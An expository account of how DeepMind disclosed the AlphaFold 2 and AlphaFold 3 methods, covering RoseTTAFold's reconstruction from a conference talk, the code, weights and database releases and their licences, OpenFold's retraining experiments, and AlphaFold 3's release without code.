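CASP and DeepMind announced the result on 30 November 2020. The main public description of the method was a talk of about thirty minutes the next day. The slides list the sequence databases and search programs, show a diagram of the two tables and the structure module, and explain the ideas behind them. They omit the network sizes, training schedule and error function, all of which another group would need to build the same system.

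AlQuraishi, who had praised DeepMind's openness two years earlier, wrote that the talk "barely resembled a methods talk". At CASP13, DeepMind had given two talks detailed enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away, and its researchers had answered questions freely at a poster session. He thought DeepMind would lose the field's goodwill if it withheld details, and hoped it would post its paper as a preprint. Structural biologists outside the contest were frustrated too, among them David Agard of the University of California, San Francisco.

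In 2018 DeepMind explained its method well but did not plan to release code. In 2020 it explained little, but at the end of its slides it promised to publish a peer-reviewed paper and said it was "working on providing broad access", which could have meant a web server, a database or the program itself.

Meanwhile, DeepMind predicted the structures of particular proteins for selected researchers and organisations, including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit in Geneva. Ewen Callaway reported this for *Nature* in a story that Portside reposted as *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses* (2021). David Baker told Callaway that the mood among academics was "doom and gloom", and asked how anyone could go on working on a problem that someone else had solved without disclosing how.

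DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told the meeting that a single prediction took 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours to days. Without more detail, AlQuraishi could not see why the design needed so much computing, and wondered if he was missing something. Part of the reason became clear when DeepMind published its code. In the contest, it had run parts of the network many times with different random samples of the alignment, and it later found that a single run was about as accurate. Using a single run cut the network's time on one processor from 9.2 minutes to 1.1 for a protein of 384 amino acids.

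### Building RoseTTAFold from a talk

Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, told Callaway that after the announcement she felt as if she had lost her job. But the talk also gave her ideas, and she, Baker and their colleagues set out to see how close a university group could get to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the features of DeepMind's method they took from the CASP14 meeting: use of the raw alignment, attention, parallel tables for sequences and pairs, a network that refines atom positions directly in three dimensions, and end-to-end training. Since DeepMind had not said how these parts fitted together, Baek and colleagues tried many ways of passing information between them. Their resulting two-track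 network, with one track for the alignment and one for distances between pairs, was considerably better than trRosetta, the basis of their own CASP14 entries.

AlphaFold 2 builds the three-dimensional structure only after it has finished processing the alignment and the pairs. Baek and colleagues then departed from this design by adding a third track that carries a three-dimensional backbone, so that all three tracks exchange information throughout. The new network, RoseTTAFold, did better than their two-track version with the same training data.

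The graphics processors used to train RoseTTAFold did not have enough memory for large proteins, so it was trained on pieces, each made up of two separate stretches of the chain totaling 260 amino acids. To predict a whole protein, the program averages the results from many pieces. One version then passes the predicted distances and orientations to Rosetta, which builds the full structure, and another produces the backbone directly.

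The group could also be misled because the talk gave so few details. The group listed an SE(3)-equivariant transformer, an attention network whose output rotates with the protein, among DeepMind's advances. DeepMind's slides did mention a "3-D equivariant transformer". But when the paper came out, *AlphaFold 2 is here*, by an Oxford doctoral student, reported that DeepMind used a much simpler mechanism than the one in RoseTTAFold, which many other groups had also been trying. DeepMind's mechanism compares distances between points attached to the amino acids, and these distances do not change when the protein turns.

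RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On the CASP14 proteins, it clearly beat every other method that Baek and colleagues compared, including their own group's entry, which had ranked second in the contest. Its average backbone error on these proteins was 2.6 ångströms for confident predictions, those with an estimated accuracy score above 0.8. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms across all the contest domains, not just the confident cases, though this measure is more forgiving because it ignores the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The gap was still substantial, particularly for anyone who needs the exact position of a few atoms.

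By 2021 the answers to CASP14 were public, so Baek and colleagues also entered RoseTTAFold in CAMEO, the continuous blind test previously used to test trRosetta. From 15 May to 19 June it outperformed all the other servers, which did not include AlphaFold 2, on the 69 targets of medium or high difficulty.

RoseTTAFold's predictions were already good enough for laboratory work. X-ray crystallographers often need a rough model of a protein before they can interpret their data. Researchers had four sets of data that they could not solve with any model available in the Protein Data Bank. They solved all four using RoseTTAFold's predictions, after models from trRosetta had also failed.

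Baek and colleagues thought the remaining gap might come from their hardware, which limited the size of the network, or from DeepMind's choice of design and its use of more computing power for each prediction. Baek also told Callaway that the laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. The experience suggests that an expert group can learn a great deal from a good talk about ideas, although the work took this group about half a year and most biologists could not have started it.

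### Whether RoseTTAFold hastened the release

Baker's group posted the RoseTTAFold preprint on 15 June 2021 and opened a public web server. Three days later Hassabis promised that DeepMind would publish its paper and give the scientific community broad free access to AlphaFold. On 15 July *Nature* published the AlphaFold 2 paper, DeepMind posted the code, and *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper. This order of events suggests, but does not establish, that RoseTTAFold pressured DeepMind into the release.

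| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | CASP and DeepMind announce the result |
| 1 December 2020 | DeepMind's talk at CASP14 |
| 11 May 2021 | *Nature* receives the AlphaFold 2 paper |
| 15 May 2021 | CAMEO starts testing RoseTTAFold |
| 15 June 2021 | RoseTTAFold preprint |
| 18 June 2021 | Hassabis promises broad free access |
| 12 July 2021 | *Nature* accepts the AlphaFold 2 paper |
| 15 July 2021 | Both papers and AlphaFold 2's code appear |
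| 22 July 2021 | AlphaFold database opens |

But DeepMind had submitted its paper five weeks before the preprint, and four days before CAMEO began testing RoseTTAFold. The Oxford student at first suggested that RoseTTAFold might have put pressure on DeepMind. He withdrew the suggestion after a source he called reputable, but did not name, told him that DeepMind had already promised open code in the manuscript it submitted in May. The published paper doesn't show whether this is true, because the reporting form in which DeepMind promises code on publication is dated 11 July, after the paper was submitted.

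There is better evidence that the paper was published quickly. *Nature* accepted it in two months, compared with more than eight for the first AlphaFold paper, and published it three days after acceptance instead of five weeks. A competing paper in *Science* could explain the hurry, but so could the importance of the result. RoseTTAFold probably did not make DeepMind release its code, though it may have brought the release forward by some weeks. RoseTTAFold did end the wait for scientists who could not run AlphaFold 2. According to UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* (2021), more than 140 research teams downloaded the program soon after it appeared, and Baker told Callaway that about 500 people had submitted more than 5,000 proteins to the server by mid-July.

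### The July 2021 release

DeepMind filled most of the gaps that it had left in its first release.

| Part | In DeepMind's release |
|---|---|
| Method description | The paper and a long supplement with pseudocode, network settings and training details |
| Input pipeline | Present, with a script that downloads the databases |
| Inference code | Present, from sequence to finished structure |
| Weights | Present: the five networks used at CASP14, and five adjusted to give an extra measure of confidence |
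| Training code | Missing |
| Training data | Public structures and sequences, with versions and dates; the predicted structures used in self-distillation are not in the paper's list |
| Outputs | A public database of predicted structures, a week later |

The supplement runs to dozens of pages. The Oxford student, who had complained of an eight-month wait, found that its ideas matched what DeepMind had presented in 2020, and he was disappointed that it held no hidden insight about proteins. He attributed the system's success mainly to engineering, specifically to many small choices about how to connect the parts, which DeepMind must have tested one after another. If he is right, the 2020 talk left out most of what made the ideas work.

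The input pipeline was by far the largest part of the package. Its databases required a download of more than 400 gigabytes and took up 2.2 terabytes of disk space, according to Galaxy Australia's *AlphaFold* (2022), a copy of DeepMind's README. Most of this was the Big Fantastic Database, a collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences, many from environmental samples, that Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University had built and that several other CASP teams also used. When Jumper and colleagues removed this database, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 0.4 points. It fell by 0.7 without a second environmental collection, and by 6.1 without both. The ProSPr team had blamed its own weak results on not having searched such collections.

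Jumper and colleagues also gave the dates and versions of the databases used in the contest, which a researcher needs to rerun the CASP14 predictions. After the contest, for example, laboratories deposited so many sequences of the COVID-19 virus that the alignment for ORF8 became quite different. One setting in the program excludes templates released after a chosen date. Another repeats the heavier computing of the contest, which takes eight times as long and raises the average score by 0.1.

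DeepMind tested the released program against the contest results and found that it matched the average accuracy, which outsiders could now check. It could not match every prediction, because the team had used earlier versions of the system for some proteins and intervened by hand for others. A university department could run the program, though not every biologist could. The Oxford student's attempt on his laptop failed, but a server with a large graphics processor gave him a prediction for every protein he tried, up to 600 amino acids long.

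Without the training code, outsiders could not test the training procedure or easily train a new version, a gap that OpenFold addressed. But they could read the network's code line by line, and they found mistakes in it. In its release notes, *Releases*, Google DeepMind thanks users for reporting problems that include a wrong argument in the function that computes the backbone error, a drop in performance under one setting, and swapped atoms in some copies of the amino acid histidine.

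DeepMind released more than *Nature* required. The journal's form required authors to give editors and reviewers access to any custom software that was central to a paper and not yet described in the literature, but only "strongly" encouraged them to deposit it in a public repository. The reviewers of DeepMind's paper included AlQuraishi and Yang Zhang, one of the company's competitors.

### The licence on the weights, and Multimer

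Jumper and colleagues stated in the paper that the source code, trained weights and inference script were available "under an open-source license". This was wrong for the weights, which DeepMind released under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, while it released the code under Apache 2.0. It had split the licences the same way for the first AlphaFold. Callaway's story correctly described the source code as free for commercial entities, but the code was of little use to a company without the weights.

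The restriction lasted about six months. In version 2.1.2, Google DeepMind changed the licence on the weights to allow commercial use with credit, and noted that the weights were unchanged. Its release notes did not explain the new licence. Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, which copied DeepMind's edits into a repository at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, includes a new weights file dated 19 January 2022 and shows that the old terms had also covered predictions made in DeepMind's online notebook. Eleven of the paper's 34 authors had filed patent applications on machine learning for predicting protein structures, two full and five provisional, so DeepMind had not given up the idea of owning the technology.

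AlphaFold 2 predicted one protein chain at a time, but many proteins work only in combination with others. DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a model trained to predict complexes, in version 2.1.0 of the package, with a weights file dated 27 October 2021. It called the new system a work in progress and released the code and weights on the same terms as the original, including the later change of licence. Version 2.2.0 brought new weights that produced far fewer clashes between chains, and version 2.3.0 brought weights meant to be more accurate on large complexes.

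The review article *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* gives Multimer a success rate of 70% for interactions between different proteins, with 26% predicted to high accuracy. For copies of the same protein, the figures are 72% and 36%. The predictions were usually roughly right but often imprecise, so a laboratory could use them to choose which contacts to test by experiment but could not rely on the details.

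The review suggests that RoseTTAFold led DeepMind to release Multimer. Baek and colleagues did predict complexes first. They had trained their network only on single proteins, yet when they gave it two or three sequences at once, in many cases it placed the chains close to their real positions, taking about half an hour. But DeepMind had told the CASP14 meeting that complexes would be its next target, so it would probably have built Multimer anyway.

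### The AlphaFold database

A week after the code release, on 22 July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which runs many public biology databases, opened a free database of predicted structures. It started with nearly all human proteins and those of a range of other species, including laboratory animals, disease-causing organisms and crops. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that, after decades of work, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind planned to extend the database to more than 100 million proteins.

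For most biologists, the database was the most useful part of the release, because they could look up any protein it contained without installing anything. DeepMind announced it in *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (2021), where it stressed that the structures were predictions and came with two measures of confidence. One rates each amino acid from 0 to 100, and users should not interpret parts rated below 50 as structure, because they may have no fixed shape. The other estimates how reliably the program has placed different parts of the protein relative to each other.

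The predicted structures had a more permissive licence than the model weights. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* (2021) let anyone use the structures, commercially or not, as long as they gave credit. In the second half of 2021, a drug company could therefore use DeepMind's predicted structure of a human protein, but could not use the weights to predict the structure of a mutated form.

Researchers still have to run the program to predict the structure of a newly designed or sequenced protein, or to see how a prediction changes with a different alignment.

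### What outsiders did with the code

The main remaining obstacle for ordinary users was the 2.2 terabytes of databases. DeepMind offered a simplified notebook that ran in a web browser on Google's computers, used no templates, and searched only part of the Big Fantastic Database. DeepMind tested this notebook on several thousand recent structures and found that it was nearly as accurate as the full version for many of them, but much less accurate for a small fraction.

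Steinegger, Sergey Ovchinnikov and Milot Mirdita developed ColabFold, a notebook that also runs in a browser but sends the sequence to a separate server. The server searches the databases with MMseqs2, a fast program that Steinegger had helped to write, so the user does not need to store any database. In the README, DeepMind linked to ColabFold as a community version and said it had not checked the notebook's accuracy.

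ColabFold was possible because DeepMind had released code for every step from sequence to structure, under terms that let others change it. ColabFold's developers could replace the sequence search and keep the rest. They were also well placed to do this, since Steinegger had co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper and Ovchinnikov the RoseTTAFold paper.

With the program in hand, scientists could also test it against experimental structures that DeepMind had not chosen. In DeepMind's own large test, Jumper and colleagues used 10,795 protein chains whose structures had been released after the cut-off for training, and found that the program's confidence scores were a good guide to its accuracy. For the 3,144 chains that had no close relative among the training structures, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. The contest figure was lower, at 0.96, but CASP scores domains separately, while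 this test measured whole chains and so included mistakes in how a protein's domains fit together.

The program's accuracy in the test fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while adding sequences beyond about 100 brought little gain. Accuracy was also much lower for proteins whose shape depends mainly on contacts with other proteins. Jumper and colleagues gave the dates and filters they had used to select the chains, so another group could assemble much the same set and run the program on it.

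In the week of the release, the Oxford student ran a quick check on two proteins he thought might be difficult. He called it interesting but "highly unrigorous", and his results show both the value and the pitfalls of such tests. The first protein was Top7, which Baker's laboratory had designed from scratch and for which the program found fewer than ten related sequences. The prediction had the right overall fold, with an error of 3.5 ångströms over all atoms and a TM score of 0.58. He had told the program to ignore templates released after 2010, but that setting limits only which structures the program can look up. Top7's structure had been public for many years before DeepMind's training cut-off in April 2018, so it was quite possibly in the network's training data. Readers can spot the problem because DeepMind published the cut-off date.

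The second protein was the heavy chain of a human antibody, whose structure was too recent to have been in the training data. The program found a very large number of related sequences, but the error over the whole chain was 5.2 ångströms and the TM score was only 0.3, barely better than a random prediction. The part that recognises the antibody's target was far more accurate, with an error of 0.4 ångströms, except in one loop that is known to be hard to predict. The student had given the program only the heavy chain, which in an antibody is bound to a second, lighter chain. That may explain much of the error, since Jumper and colleagues had named dependence on other chains as one of the program's main weaknesses.

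Later comparisons were more systematic. *Comprehensive assessment of protein loop modeling programs on large-scale datasets* compared AlphaFold 2 (version 2.1.1) and RoseTTAFold (version 1.1.0) with other programs on loops, the irregular stretches of a protein that are often the hardest to predict. Because the paper gives the version numbers, others can install the same programs and repeat the test.

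## OpenFold: retraining AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind's training code

With DeepMind's July 2021 package, a well-equipped laboratory could run AlphaFold 2 on any protein but could not train it. In June 2022, a group of academics released OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that they had written and trained themselves, along with the training code and data. It was about as accurate as DeepMind's version, and the group used it for experiments that outsiders could not have run with the original release.

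### Questions the weights could not answer

A researcher who has only a finished network can test its predictions but can't find out what it would have learned from different data. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 protein chains whose structures laboratories had worked out over decades, and nobody outside DeepMind could test whether it needed so many. This matters for other molecules such as RNA. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenFold*, the project's main paper, that the Protein Data Bank contains only 1,664 RNA structures. If the design needs a hundred thousand examples, it is of little use for RNA.

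Retraining also lets developers adapt a system to new tasks. DeepMind built AlphaFold-Multimer by retraining AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, which for some time only DeepMind could do. Other groups could fine-tune the released weights. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, many settled for that because the alignments needed for full retraining took so much computation. But a fine-tuned network retains what it learned in its original training, so researchers can't use it to test how the design would handle proteins that weren't in the original training data.

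Outsiders also lacked an exact list of the training data, which they needed to tell whether a benchmark protein was new to AlphaFold 2. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports a study of proteins that switch between two quite different shapes. The researchers wanted to know whether AlphaFold 2 had been trained on both shapes, so they looked up their proteins in OpenFold's published training list and found them all. The list is only a substitute, since OpenFold's training structures run to December 2021 and those for DeepMind's original weights stop in April 2018.

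### Rebuilding the code and the data

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had moved to Columbia University, started the project in 2021 with Nazim Bouatta of Harvard Medical School and Gustaf Ahdritz, a student. They wrote OpenFold in PyTorch, a more widely used machine-learning framework than the one DeepMind used, but kept the network's calculations the same so either program can use the other's weights.

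This gave the OpenFold group a way to check its work. OpenFold's README describes tests that run parts of both programs side by side and, for most parts, allow the outputs to differ by at most 0.0001. RoseTTAFold's developers had worked from a talk and had no code to check against. Where DeepMind's paper and code disagreed, the OpenFold group followed the code. For the training procedure, however, it had to rely mainly on DeepMind's written description.

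The alignments took more than four million hours of computing, far more than anything else. DeepMind had made its alignments from public databases but had not released them. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenFold group made its own. The group ran three separate database searches for each of the 140,000 unique chains in the Protein Data Bank, and a single sensitive search can take several hours. It then computed an alignment for each of 16 million clusters of related sequences.

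The group also had to recreate the self-distillation set of predicted structures. They started from the 16 million alignments and repeatedly removed the one whose main protein turned up in the most other alignments, until no main protein turned up in any alignment but its own. They then dropped very short and very long proteins, and alignments with fewer than 200 sequences. This left 270,262 proteins, compared with the 355,993 DeepMind had reported from the same database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect they interpreted the first filtering step differently from DeepMind, because the AlphaFold 2 paper describes it somewhat ambiguously.

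### How close OpenFold came

The group trained the network on 44 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors for about 50,000 processor-hours, or nearly seven weeks if all of them ran nonstop. They tested it on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, the continuous blind test, using lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between amino acids that lie near each other. Ahdritz and colleagues report that OpenFold averaged 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.913. On 90 domains from the 2022 CASP, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a gap well within the margin of error. In OpenFold's launch statement, a vice president of Arzeda, one of the companies backing the project, had said that OpenFold was more accurate on average than AlphaFold 2, but the published figures support only parity.

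OpenFold's match with AlphaFold 2 is not fully independent, because the OpenFold group used DeepMind's weights to produce the predicted structures for self-distillation. DeepMind had trained a first network for this step, but the group did not have the resources to do the same. Experimental structures made up only about a quarter of the training samples, so for the rest OpenFold was learning to reproduce AlphaFold 2's own predictions. A network trained this way might match AlphaFold 2 even if the group had got part of the procedure wrong.

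Better evidence comes from 15 short training runs that used only experimental structures. After 10,000 steps, compared with more than 75,000 in the full training, the median lDDT on 180 CAMEO proteins was 0.868. The fully trained network scored 0.907 on the same proteins. The rebuilt procedure therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without DeepMind's weights, though nobody on the project tested whether it could close the remaining gap the same way.

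Ahdritz and colleagues also list mistakes they found too late to correct, because they could not afford to train the network again. The worst was a bug that removed templates (known structures of related proteins) from all self-distillation samples during the longest phase of training. OpenFold matches AlphaFold 2 overall but does worse on some tasks that depend on templates. For those tasks, users can load DeepMind's weights into OpenFold.

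Another problem was that in some runs the score stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 for thousands of steps before jumping above 0.8. The group could not tell whether the cause was an error in its own code or a property of AlphaFold 2. With DeepMind's training code, it could have run the original and compared.

The OpenFold group fixed the problem by changing how training caps the error for very bad predictions. A prediction over the cap gives the network no indication of how to improve. DeepMind applied the cap to every protein in 90% of the batches (a batch is the set of proteins that the network processes before each update), so the network could learn little from those batches early in training, when almost every prediction is very bad. The OpenFold group instead applied the cap to about 90% of the proteins within each batch. All 15 runs with the new rule learned quickly. Of five runs with the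 old rule, two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did.

### Training on less

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 processor-hours, 3% of the full training time. The group could therefore train it many times on reduced data and measure how much accuracy it lost.

In one set of experiments, Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold on random samples of between 1,000 and 17,000 protein chains, without self-distillation, to keep out information from the full data. With 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the total, the score passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps, while a network trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000. With only 1,000 chains it still reached 0.64. They compare this with the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at the 2018 CASP, and conclude that the new design needs about a hundredth of the data. That estimate is rough, because the two scores were measured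 on different proteins and OpenFold also had newer sequence databases. Ahdritz and colleagues add that networks trained so briefly do not learn rarer structural features or how to tell a good structure from a bad one.

A random sample still contains most kinds of protein, so the group ran a harder test that removed whole kinds. They used CATH, which sorts protein domains into four classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies, or specific folds. They set aside 100 topologies for testing and trained OpenFold on all, half, a tenth or a twentieth of the rest. They did the same with architectures.

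They also trained one network on proteins made mostly of α-helices, in which the chain coils like a spring, and another on proteins made mostly of β-sheets, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. They tested both networks on proteins that combine α-helices and β-sheets. They trained all these networks for about 7,000 steps without templates.

Each network had its own test proteins, so the group also scored them all on the same CAMEO proteins:

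| Training data | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 0.806 |
| Half of them | 0.786 |
| 10% of them | 0.678 |
| 5% of them | 0.567 |
| All remaining architectures | 0.795 |
| Half of them | 0.763 |
| 10% of them | 0.627 |
| 5% of them | 0.586 |
| Mostly helices | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheets | 0.713 |

Reducing the variety of the training proteins hurt accuracy more than reducing their number. A network trained on 10% of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, was less accurate than one trained on 5,000 random chains. Still, both the helix network and the sheet network scored above 0.7 on the mixed proteins. On the CAMEO proteins, the helix network also identified 74% of the amino acids in sheets.

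AlQuraishi said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that the system could predict the rough geometry of sheets even when trained only on helices. This slightly overstates the result, because the "mostly helices" proteins included some sheets. The helix network also failed to form sheets properly in a human protein made almost entirely of them, and it put a small helix in part of the structure.

DeepMind's tests could not have shown this, because even a recent chain without close relatives in the training data may have a fold that appears there. The OpenFold group knew which folds were missing from each network's training data because it had removed them. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as fragments and single helices, and not from the shapes of whole proteins. They also note that every network was given the alignments, which carry a good deal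 of structural information. The results are therefore weak evidence about molecules with no informative alignment.

Later work found a limit to this generalisation. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 network without the alternative shapes of proteins that can take more than one. The new network, CFold, predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate. It consistently failed on proteins that switch between quite different folds. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test whether AlphaFold 2 had memorised such shapes, and concluded that some of its correct predictions depend on its training set. It seems that the network can predict an unfamiliar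 fold from a good alignment, but that it often gets a protein's second fold right only because that fold was in its training data.

### The order in which the network learns

The group also saved OpenFold's weights at many points during training and had each version predict the structures of the same proteins. Outsiders could not do this with AlphaFold 2 because DeepMind had released only the final weights.

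Early in training, the predicted structures grew roughly along one dimension, then two, then three. The network also learned to predict short pieces before whole proteins. After 1,000 steps, pieces of ten amino acids scored above 50 out of 100 on average, while whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000 the scores were about 90 and 70, and by the end of training the gap had narrowed to ten points.

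Helices became recognisable first, then sheets, then rarer structures, roughly in order of how common they are. Most helices appeared whole, not piece by piece. Sheets took hundreds of steps longer than the overall shape to reach their final accuracy. The group identified helices and sheets with a standard program that detects precise hydrogen-bond patterns, so it may have missed some that the network had already placed roughly.

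The last and most computationally demanding phase of training hardly improved overall accuracy, even on proteins of more than 500 amino acids. It mainly corrected chemically impossible details, and did so quickly. A laboratory that wants to test a new model design can therefore cut that phase short.

### Who paid, and what they released

Most of the money and computing came from public bodies, charities and other companies. The Flatiron Institute, OpenBioML, Stability AI and NVIDIA provided computing, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) gave the team time on two of its supercomputers, according to TACC's *AI, Computation, and the Folds of Life* (2024). The team also used a US Department of Energy computing centre. Several of the scientists had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the defence research agency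 DARPA.

Part of this effort duplicated work that DeepMind had already done, above all the millions of hours spent on alignments. But OpenFold also improved on AlphaFold 2. It runs three to five times faster on most proteins and can handle complexes of more than 4,000 amino acids on a single processor, while AlphaFold 2 crashes beyond 2,500.

Other developers began using the training code even before the full release. *FastFold*, first posted in March 2022, took OpenFold as a baseline and cut the training time from 11 days to under three. In *ScaleFold*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024) report that NVIDIA engineers started from OpenFold and shortened the first phase of training from seven days to ten hours by spreading the work over up to 2,080 processors. Meta used parts of OpenFold in ESMFold, and used ESMFold to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins from microbes.

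The group announced OpenFold on 22 June 2022 with about 400,000 alignments, and the collection later grew to the full 16 million. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the weights and data are under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, so companies can use all three. The preprint followed in November 2022, and *Nature Methods* published the paper in May 2024, nearly three years after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper.

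Six days after the June announcement, AlQuraishi's laboratory and four companies, Arzeda, Cyrus Biotechnology, Outpace Bio and Genentech's Prescient Design, presented themselves as the OpenFold consortium, a project of the non-profit Open Molecular Software Foundation. Employees of all four companies co-wrote the *Nature Methods* paper, and AlQuraishi advises Cyrus. Readers can check the results, however, because the code, weights and data are public.

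One of the project's original aims was to give drug companies a model they could use. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Non-Profit AI Consortium Adds Pharma Companies* dates the consortium's founding to February 2022, a month after DeepMind opened its own weights to commercial use. The companies joined anyway, so they evidently wanted more than a commercial licence for the finished weights. Cyrus's chief executive, Lucas Nivon, said that the training code would let companies train specialised versions for drug discovery. Bouatta told TACC that scientists can train OpenFold on their own data, which the public version of AlphaFold 2 does not allow.

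Understanding AI reports that drug companies did not want to depend on Google. The OpenFold consortium's paying members vote on its research priorities and get its models for internal use shortly before the public does. Its chair, Woody Sherman, told Dogum (2025), in *OpenFold3 Released*, that companies can pool expertise and computing through the consortium without exposing their own data. By April 2025 it had 24 member companies, six of them global pharmaceutical firms. OpenFold announced eleven more members in June 2026, and by then had moved on to OpenFold3, its attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 3.

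## AlphaFold 3: a Nature paper published without code

On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to find new drugs, published a paper on AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. The companies described the method in detail but released neither code nor weights. Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, which allowed up to ten predictions a day. By the end of the month, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter of protest to the journal.

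### The preview of October 2023

The companies had already announced an unfinished version on 31 October 2023 in a blog post, Google DeepMind's *A glimpse of the next generation of AlphaFold* (2023), and published its results in a technical note, Google DeepMind's *Performance and structural coverage of the latest, in-development AlphaFold model* (2023).

For drug discovery, the main advance was in predicting how ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins, attach to them. Chemists usually do this with a docking program, which starts from a known structure of the protein and looks for the position where the ligand fits best. AlphaFold 3 needed only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure.

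DeepMind tested the model on PoseBusters, a public set of 428 experimental structures of proteins with bound ligands. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were typically less than 2 ångströms from their real positions after the predicted binding site was aligned with the real one. The model succeeded on 73.6% of the set, and Vina, a widely used docking program, on 52.3%. Vina had an advantage because it received the protein's real structure, with the binding site already formed, and a box marking the site's approximate location.

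The other results were mostly as strong:

| Prediction | New model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand bound to a protein | 73.6% correct | 52.3% (Vina) |
| Two proteins bound together | 78.1% correct | 68.9% (AlphaFold 2.3, the latest version of Multimer) |
| Antibody bound to its target | 51.5% correct | 21.2% (AlphaFold 2.3) |
| Protein bound to DNA | 62.9 out of 100 | 28.2 (RoseTTAFold2NA, an academic model) |
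| RNA alone | 48.6 out of 100 | 54.5 (a CASP entry that human experts had helped to make) |

DeepMind called the note a "results-only progress report". It listed the model's inputs and outputs, explained how the companies had chosen and scored the test cases, and gave the cut-off date for the training structures. It did not explain how the network worked. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs.

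### Building a structure from random positions

*Nature* received the full paper on 19 December 2023, seven weeks after the preview, and accepted it on 29 April 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) finally explained the method.

AlphaFold 3 keeps the outline of AlphaFold 2, in which a large network fills in a table of pairs and a final module turns the table into atom positions. The table can now cover the building blocks of DNA and RNA and the single atoms of a ligand as well as amino acids, so it can describe mixtures of these molecules. The new network also relies less on the multiple sequence alignment, which it processes in four small blocks and then discards. The 48 blocks that follow work mainly on the table of pairs.

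AlphaFold 3 replaces the final module of AlphaFold 2, which moved amino acids into place as rigid pieces, a method that does not suit a ligand. The new module uses diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. DeepMind took known structures, shifted the atoms by random amounts, and trained the module to recover the original positions. The module learns local chemistry, such as the lengths of bonds, from small shifts and the overall arrangement of the molecules from large ones. To make a prediction, the program starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Since the module learns chemistry from examples, DeepMind could drop most of the special rules that AlphaFold 2 had needed for amino acids, and the model could handle almost any ligand.

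Diffusion also brought new errors. Parts of many proteins have no fixed shape, and a diffusion model tends to generate a plausible one anyway. DeepMind reduced the problem by training AlphaFold 3 on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts long, loose loops for such parts. In some predictions, whole chains overlapped. In 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions, the ligand had the wrong handedness. For some proteins that change shape when a ligand binds, AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed, ligand-bound shape even when the ligand was absent.

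Each random start gives a somewhat different structure, so AlphaFold 3 makes several and ranks them by confidence score. A few starts are enough for most molecules, but for antibodies the top-ranked prediction was still improving after 1,000 starts.

### What came with the paper

The paper's code availability statement ends, "Code is not provided." The only time DeepMind had released less was before it published any paper on the first AlphaFold.

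| Part | In the May 2024 release |
|---|---|
| Method description | The paper and a long supplement with pseudocode and training settings |
| Input pipeline | Missing, though the paper lists the databases and their versions |
| Inference code | Missing |
| Weights | Missing |
| Training code | Missing |
| Training data | Public structures and sequences, with versions and dates |
| Outputs | The predictions for the PoseBusters set, and a server that returned new ones on request |

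The server was free, for non-commercial use only, and required no computing skill. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could get what she needed from it. But people who develop methods need to run a program on thousands of cases, and the server allowed ten predictions a day at launch. The limit soon rose to 20. By July 2025 it was 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

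Even the higher limits ruled out repeating DeepMind's tests. The antibody test covered 71 complexes, with 1,000 random starts for each. If each server request counts as one start, a scientist making ten requests a day would need about 19 years to repeat it.

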